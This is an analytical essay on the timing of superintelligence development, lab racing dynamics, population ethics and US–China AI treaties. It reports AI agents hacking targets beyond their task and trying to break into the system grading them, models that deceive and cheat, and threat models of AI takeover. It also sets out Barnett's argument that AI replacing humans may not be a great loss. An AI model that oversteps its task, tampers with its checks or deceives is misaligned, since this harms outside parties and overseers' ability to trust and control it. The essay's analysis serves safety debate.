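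Ord answers that an argument for progress based on impatience amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". This is a strong reply if the discount rate reflects only impatience. Another commenter on *Responses to Toby Ord's critique* suggests a small discount because nobody knows how long humanity will exist. That is a better reason, but the timing models that include background risk already account for it, so adding it to the discount rate would count the same danger twice.

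For people who count only their own lives, discounting can favour either building AI sooner or waiting longer. The table applies the formulas in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to a starting risk of 50% that safety work cuts by 10% each year.

| Life after a successful launch | Best wait with no discounting | Best wait at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
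| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

If superintelligence only makes life longer, most of its benefit comes centuries from now. Discounting the future shrinks that benefit, so people have less reason to rush and more reason to protect the years they already have. If superintelligence also makes life much better, some of the benefit begins at launch, and discounting gives people a reason not to delay it. At this rate of safety progress, the two effects cancel out when life after launch is about 23% better than life now. Among people who expect life to become much better, those who discount the future should therefore be in more of a hurry than those who don't.

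### If AI successors carried on

Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that an existential catastrophe leaves the future empty, or nearly so. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI takeover might not, and that this undermines the usual impersonal case for delay. His argument has four premises:

1. The usual case says that human extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so a small cut in the risk is worth a long wait.
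2. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation. AI systems that killed or replaced us could go on to build one across the galaxy.
3. An impartial utilitarian counts any being with experiences or preferences, whatever its species and whatever it is made of.
4. Nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one, and it might be worth more.

If all four are true, extinction by AI would still be a disaster for the people who died, as Barnett says, but it wouldn't be an astronomical loss. The decision about delay would then depend mainly on the interests of people alive now, who could also gain from better medicine. In Barnett's example, a ten-year pause cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die in those ten years, and he supposes that AI could have saved them. He concludes that many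 people who want delay are really relying on a preference for the human species. He points out that every generation dies and gives way to another, and it isn't obvious to him that giving way to AI would be much worse.

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay by showing that AI successors would have less valuable lives, but he complains that hardly anyone does. His argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, though. If an AI civilisation would be 90% as valuable as a human one, a takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value, and by Bostrom's exchange rate, cutting the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of a million years. If the AI civilisation would be 10% more valuable, then by the same arithmetic, it would be better to let AI take over. The argument therefore works only if AI successors would be at least as good as us on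 average, which is a stronger claim than that they would have some value, or even a lot.

One reason for doubt is that AI successors might not experience anything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that AI must be conscious to be a threat, since training can produce complex strategic behaviour either way. So an AI capable of defeating humanity could still fill the galaxy with activity that nobody enjoys. Barnett finds this unlikely. Many effective altruists think that consciousness depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of, and he expects commercial pressure to produce AI agents with complex preferences. He adds that the usual arguments for AI risk assume such preferences too. But to be dangerous, an AI needs preferences only in the sense that it steers towards some outcomes, and even a thermostat has a preference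 about temperature in that sense. If there is an even chance that AI successors would feel nothing, their civilisation would have to be twice as good as ours if they did feel something, to make up for that risk.

Critics of Barnett's argument also doubt that AI successors would have good values. Our grandchildren will inherit our genes and much of our culture, so they will probably share many of our values. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a badly aligned AI could pursue goals that no human being wants. Barnett replies that people will train AI systems on human data, so the systems' goals won't be random, and that "human values" is a vague standard because people disagree so much.

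*Against Coercion* (2026) raises the more hopeful possibility that an advanced AI might discover and adopt moral truths, whatever its designers wanted, if those truths are objective in the way mathematical truths are. This requires that such truths exist and that the AI cares about them once it knows them. Barnett rejects objective moral truths, so he can't rely on this idea.

His premises can also support delay. If ten more years of work would make the lives of AI successors just 1% better for a billion years, even an impersonal utilitarian who had no objection to AI replacing humans should wait.

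An AI takeover could also harm the people alive at the time. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes it as an ethical catastrophe if humanity lost control of its future, if people lost the ability to lead flourishing lives, or if they died. These would be harms even if humanity's successors had moral worth. But a person-affecting view already weighs all three against what existing people might gain from AI, so they don't restore the case for delay based on the astronomical number of possible future lives.

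### Choices that change who is born

Person-affecting views have a difficulty with future people, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman could conceive now and have a child whose life would be barely worth living, or wait a few months and have a different child with a wonderful life. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, she hasn't made the child she has worse off, because that child would otherwise never have existed. A simple person-affecting view therefore implies that her decision wasn't wrong.

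Decisions about AI would change which people are born, and the change would be huge in scale. A ten-year pause would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived from a different sperm and egg is a different person. Bostrom says in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* that, for this reason, our choices would typically make no future person better or worse off. Person-affecting views are supposed to protect people who "will exist anyway", but that group includes hardly anyone born a century from now. Suppose a rushed launch gave everyone in the 22nd century a bleak but tolerable life, while a slower one would have given different people splendid lives. On the simple person-affecting view, that would be no objection to rushing.

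Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, makes it harder to accept by adding a third option. You can create Amy with a well-being of 1, Bobby with 100, or both with 10 each. Creating Amy alone seems wrong, since creating both would be better for her and would also give Bobby a good life. Creating both seems wrong too, since Bobby could have had 100. The only option left is to create Bobby alone. But the simple view allowed creating Amy alone when the only alternative was creating Bobby alone, so adding an option that nobody should take has made creating Amy alone wrong.

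On other person-affecting views, we should create Bobby instead of Amy, even though they are different people. Thornley tests these views by splitting the choice in two. A couple has Amy now and decides decades later whether to have Bobby. If they must then have Bobby because of what they did decades earlier, their duty depends on something that seems irrelevant. If they don't have to, they can end up with Amy and not Bobby in two steps, even though choosing that outcome in one step would be wrong on these views. A defender could say that the couple did wrong only if they knew from the start that they would get the second chance, but then whether the act was wrong depends on what they expected.

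Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* describes a person-affecting theory meant to solve the non-identity problem and avoid the "repugnant conclusion". That conclusion is a difficulty for impersonal views that simply add up well-being, because they imply that a world of excellent lives would be worse than one with a vastly larger population whose lives were barely worth living. Thornley says the two-part argument applies to every possible person-affecting view, which would include Meacham's. In a second paper, *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley considers imaginary cases in which one person splits into two, and argues that person-affecting views either face problems like those of impersonal views or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

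These arguments make it hard to believe that the happiness of future people doesn't matter at all, but they give much less support to Bostrom's exchange rate. Someone can think that future lives count for something, and that creating Bobby is better than creating Amy, without agreeing that a one-in-ten-million chance of saving the far future is worth the lives of nearly everyone alive.

### Children, parents and humanity

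Most people's concerns don't fit neatly into either view. Jan Kulveit objected to Bostrom's calculation on the grounds that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and may want to live in a world they understand. Counting years of life leaves out all of these wishes. Bostrom replied that AI could help people understand the world, and that concern for ageing parents offsets concern for children. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

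That wish could easily change the answer. In the example at the start of this section, launching now gives the average person an 80% chance of living to benefit. Waiting lowers that to about 78% but raises humanity's chance of surviving by five percentage points. So a person should favor waiting if they care about humanity's survival more than about 36% as much as they care about living to benefit themselves. Wanting humanity to continue, as people want a family or a language to continue, is enough, even if they don't believe that unborn people have any claim on us.

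It is unclear how much people want humanity to continue. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that falling birth rates and governments' neglect of the distant future suggest people don't want it very much. The same participant cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked in the simplest way didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad. Another participant pointed out that governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years, and predicted that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on the current population, and may leave future generations worse off by running up debts.

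Falling birth rates are poor evidence that people don't care about humanity's future, because a person can decide not to have children and still be appalled at the idea that nobody will. Barnett offers a more direct test, a choice between two scenarios. In the first, everyone alive gets a century of utopia, then humanity goes painlessly extinct and conscious aliens arrive. In the second, everyone alive endures two hellish years and a painful death, then a new set of humans takes their place. He expects most people to prefer the first. They probably would, but mostly because people hate suffering. The infertility example is a cleaner test because everyone alive has a happy life and only the future of humanity is at stake.

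The people who decide when to launch may also care less about humanity's future than most people do. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept a larger risk than is rational for humanity as a whole.

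## Why people who fear catastrophe build AI anyway

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He also says that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He works there anyway. People in his position often defend their choice with an argument that has three premises:

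1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one company does.
2. The danger will be lower if a careful developer is in the lead.
3. A careful developer that joins the race won't speed it up enough to cancel that benefit.

If all three are true, the world is safer if a careful company builds AI than if it stays out. This argument can hold even when P(doom) is high. Fear of AI can be a reason to build it, because the more dangerous a careless leader would be, the more good a careful one might do.

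### How much haste a careful leader can afford

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a launch by a careless leader would carry a 25% risk of catastrophe, and that a careful leader launching on the same date would cut this to 20%. Suppose too that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the careful company's entry brings the launch forward by two years, the world loses two years of that research, and the risk at launch is

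20% / (0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 24.7%

The company has then achieved almost nothing. It does harm if it brings the launch forward by more than about 2.1 years, a limit that depends on how fast safety research is progressing.

| Risk removed each year | Most the launch can move forward without raising the risk | Risk if it moves forward two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 years | 22.2% |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 24.7% |
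| 20% | 1 year | 31.3% |
| 47%, as in the AI Futures Project's worked example | 4 months | 71% |

A careful leader lowers the risk largely by using what safety researchers have found. If safety research achieves very little, one could conclude from the table that haste does little harm, but it is also hard to see where the five-point improvement would come from. Being ahead wouldn't provide much of it, because if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, a company that spent all of a six-month lead on safety would lower a 25% risk only to 23.7%.

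The company also has to be leading at launch. If it has a 40% chance of leading, and makes no difference to the risk when it isn't, the expected risk is 23% instead of 20%. The company can then bring the launch forward by only about nine and a half months before it does harm.

This argument can increase the risk when several companies accept it. Suppose three companies each think they are careful and the other two are careless, and each company's entry brings the launch forward by a year. Each company expects a risk of about 30.9% if it stays out and the other two join (25% / 0.9²), and about 27.4% if it joins and leads (20% / 0.9³), so they all join. Even if all three are as careful as they believe, the risk is then 27.4%, compared with 25% if none of them had joined.

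Some people who warned about the dangers of AI went on to found AI companies. Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who warned that AI with the wrong goals would put its own survival first, later left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. Elon Musk said AI was "far more dangerous than nukes" and then started an AI company. These examples come from *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

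### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest defence by someone who runs such a company, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks "very small".

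Amodei argues that a careful company can change how its rivals behave, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The company publishes safety techniques that its rivals can copy, and competes with them for staff who care about safety. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

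This makes the case for building easier to defend in one respect, because a careful company could then reduce the risk without being in the lead. But Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, and the calculation above can't be done without that number.

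Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, improving them isn't worth the race to superintelligence. He adds that Anthropic could set a good example from second place, which would speed up the field less.

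Amodei also has reasons to build that don't depend on what rivals do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and the second objection would remain even if everyone else were proven willing to stop. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

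### Money, optimism and beliefs that people don't feel

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a more cynical explanation. An OpenAI researcher who expects disaster may reason that OpenAI will go ahead without them, and that Google would go ahead without OpenAI. By staying, the researcher gets a six- or seven-figure salary, the respect of important people and perhaps a share of enormous power. Musk offered similar reasoning in 2025, when he said that AI was happening with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that even if it turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

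One researcher changes the risk of catastrophe only slightly, though a slight change can mean many lives. Suppose 2,000 researchers are equally responsible for bringing a launch forward by two years, or about nine hours each. If the risk that AI kills everyone is 25% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, losing nine hours of safety research raises it by about 0.0026 percentage points, which is over 200,000 expected deaths among people now alive. But if a successful launch would prevent nearly all deaths, launching nine hours sooner would save at most about 60,000 lives. These inputs are invented, but anyone who accepts roughly similar ones has to regard the choice of job as important.

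Yudkowsky and Soares think money and status are part of the explanation, but that people overstate their importance. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they put more weight on a culture that has got used to extreme risk. Engineers generally design bridges so that the chance of serious structural failure over 50 years is below 1 in 100,000, while AI researchers casually exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Anaesthetists had also got used to a risk they could reduce. Their patients' death rate stayed roughly level for over two decades because it looked low by medical standards, then fell to about a hundredth of that level after they adopted simple monitoring rules. That history also supports Amodei, because it shows how much a profession can lower a risk once its members decide to.

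Yudkowsky and Soares also attribute the decision to optimism. They compare AI executives' risk estimates to a contractor's promise that a first bridge has at most a 20% chance of delays. Nobody should believe such a promise, and they think the executives' estimates are no more credible because none of the executives can describe a detailed plan for aligning superintelligence. They also suspect that some executives don't feel the danger they describe. They argue that someone who really imagined the deaths of their friends and two billion children wouldn't predict the end of the world and then joke that there will be great companies in the meantime.

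Yudkowsky and Soares say that selection also plays a part, since people who fully understood the danger didn't found AI companies, and those who did had found some way to convince themselves it would be all right. They think people only later began to argue that China will otherwise build superintelligence first, because OpenAI's founders didn't say this at the start. They add that anyone who thought both an American and a Chinese superintelligence would be horrible should at least have raised the idea of a treaty.

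Yudkowsky and Soares knew many of these people before the companies existed, so their account is better than guesswork, though they call parts of it a guess. It doesn't show whether the argument for building is sound, since a researcher who stays for the money may still be right that a rival would go ahead. Their point about treaties is harder to dismiss because it gives a way to test sincerity. People who build AI only because others will should want an agreement that stops the others, and during 2026 many of them asked for one.

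### The builders ask for a slower race

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked for tools that would make it possible to slow development across the whole frontier, not for an immediate slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Critics soon pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026).

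Jacob Coxon described the same problem more bluntly when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that Coxon said the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure on them, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers who can see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone, and he left the industry. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," Amodei replied, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

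Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. One reason he wanted to slow down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the summer's attacks on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

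He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that the United States then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, in a reply that Manton Reece quotes in a blog post also called *Pacing the Frontier*. This is a fairly good example of the "Race to the Top", though letting evaluators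 in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down.

In his November essay, Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases that present an unacceptable risk. He also wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before developers can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

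In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much these measures would delay AI progress. Even if the 60–90 day wait started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept the rule throughout. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These estimates are medians with wide margins of error.

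At 10% safety progress a year, a five-month delay would lower a 25% risk to 23.9%. At the 47% rate in the AI Futures Project's example, it would lower the risk to 19.2%, about as much as the careful leader in the first calculation was supposed to achieve. So Amodei's proposal could be a minor improvement or a large one, depending on a rate nobody has measured. Lifland wants many years of delay because he doesn't think researchers are just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.

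### Critics on both sides

Some critics think Anthropic is the main cause of the race it complains about. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) announced a statement calling for curbs on the company's political influence. The signatories included co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, Nobel laureates, and Steven Pinker, who considers most doom scenarios preposterous. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces" for warning in public about AI that improves itself while boasting to investors that it gives them a competitive advantage.

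The institute's evidence includes Anthropic's filing to go public, in which the company discloses that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. The institute also says that in 2026 Anthropic abandoned promises to pause unsafe development. If so, that counts against the "Race to the Top", because rivals can copy a weakened promise as easily as a new safeguard.

If Anthropic has accelerated the field, as it is accused of doing, that would weaken the argument for building. If the methods that helped Anthropic roughly double its pace also doubled everyone else's, an AI that was four years away would arrive in two. In the example, a two-year acceleration offset nearly all the benefit of a careful leader. However, OpenAI was also automating its research, so Anthropic would be responsible for only part of any such acceleration.

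Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doesn't want him to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The November essay partly answers this objection by calling for laws. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the essay warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

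Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. A large company can afford audits and risk assessments that might put a small one out of business. But the waiting period would most burden companies whose models are already good at AI research, including Anthropic. A rule that benefits the company that proposed it can still make people safer, so Congress would have to judge the danger separately. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton thinks its chances could improve when the Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may still resist.

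The programmer Armin Ronacher shares many of Amodei's concerns but opposes his remedy. In *P(doom)* (2026), Ronacher doubts that AI will cause extinction even if nobody slows down, and worries much more about what a few powerful companies are doing to everybody else. He thinks that only OpenAI and Anthropic matter at the frontier, and that METR, which would help to police them, has close ties to both. He also thinks the models causing trouble are closed American ones. He writes that a powerful technology that everyone can use "comes with built-in pacing", and he would have preferred regulators to force companies to publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model.

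Ronacher has a point that companies spend so much on the race partly because the winner can charge for something nobody else has, and that they would spend less if they had to give their models away. But a company can't take back weights it has published. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, or good enough to automate AI research, no agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic could stop other people from using it. Ronacher's policy might slow the leaders while making it much more likely that someone else would carry on. He finds that acceptable because he doesn't expect a catastrophe.

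### Officials who think the risk is already too high

In Washington, the "someone else" is usually China, so the views of national security professionals on the race matter. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology between April and July 2026. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Among those who estimated both the chance of an AI catastrophe and the chance they would accept, 61% put the actual chance at or above the acceptable one. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years.

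The 61% would not necessarily stop, because an official can think the race is already too dangerous and still want the United States to stay in it if it would otherwise continue with China in front. In the same survey, 72% ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among the three greatest threats to national security. Respondents still preferred a balance between speed and safety that leaned towards caution, and they had little confidence that institutions were ready to provide the safeguards they wanted.

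The 61% is best treated as approximate. It includes people whose estimate exactly matched their limit. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to superintelligence, supported the survey, and officials willing to answer over 70 questions about AI may worry about it more than their colleagues do. But the figure would have to be very wrong for the national security establishment to be at ease with the race.

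### What would stop someone else from building it

The claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway is partly self-fulfilling. If five companies each carry on only because they expect the other four to, all five expectations come true, yet all five might stop if they could do it together. This differs from a race in which each company would carry on even if the others stopped. The builders' statements in 2026 suggest that several of them would stop if the others did, or want people to think so. A better test than their statements is whether they accept limits that put them at a disadvantage.

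Governments face the same problem with more at stake. Suppose a government thinks that racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe whatever its rival does, and that the risk would fall to 10% if both countries slowed down. It also thinks that slowing down while the rival secretly raced ahead would be half as bad as a certain catastrophe. If q is the chance that the rival cheats successfully, slowing down is the better choice when

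10% × (1 − q) + 50% × q < 25%

q < 37.5%

In an example with invented numbers, a government that considers being overtaken by its rival half as bad as a catastrophe needs to be only about 63% sure that the rival will keep a treaty before signing it. If the government considers being overtaken as bad as a catastrophe, it needs to be at least 83% sure. Two officials with the same P(doom) can therefore disagree about a treaty because one of them fears Chinese dominance more. The example also shows why people who fear defeat most ask for the strictest inspections.

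Amodei belongs to this second group. In a passage that Ronacher quotes, he says that any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating wouldn't threaten the other side's military survival. The second option is easier to achieve because inspectors only have to catch a serious violation before the cheater can turn it into a decisive lead. If cheating would take a year to produce that lead and inspectors would notice within three months, the other country would have at least nine months to respond.

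How hard that is depends on what the agreement limits. Inspectors could confirm a halt to large training runs by checking that data centres were idle. A waiting period like Amodei's would be much harder to check, because the chips would still be running and inspectors would have to find out whether a model was answering customers or designing its successor. They would need something like the access Anthropic has given its evaluators, at every major AI company in both countries. The agreement would also have to cover secret government projects, and new developers would have to be too far behind to overtake the companies that were waiting.

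China's behaviour is the other uncertainty. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have world-class researchers and are held back mainly by a shortage of computing power. It says they have stayed close to American labs by exploiting loopholes in US export controls and copying American models' innovations on a large scale. Anthropic uses this to argue for defending the US lead, but the account also weakens the claim that China would soon build superintelligence even if America slowed down. If Chinese labs rely partly on copying, they would have less to copy after an American slowdown. They would probably catch up first, but it is unclear how fast they could advance alone after that.

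China would also need a reason to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that binds both sides. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if the two countries agreed on warning signs and on brakes that they could enforce. The hotline they have set up for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds, is a small step, but it commits neither side to slow down. Better evidence that China would slow down would be Chinese officials letting foreign inspectors into their largest data centres, or Chinese companies holding back a model that would have put them ahead. Chinese officials could reasonably ask for the same from America.

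Lifland and Amodei disagree about what to do before such evidence exists. Amodei would keep building, more slowly, while governments negotiate. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to get a deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without losing. If American companies had a six-month lead, a three-month pause would still leave them ahead. If safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, three more months of it would lower a 25% risk by less than one percentage point, so most of the pause's value would depend on how China responded.
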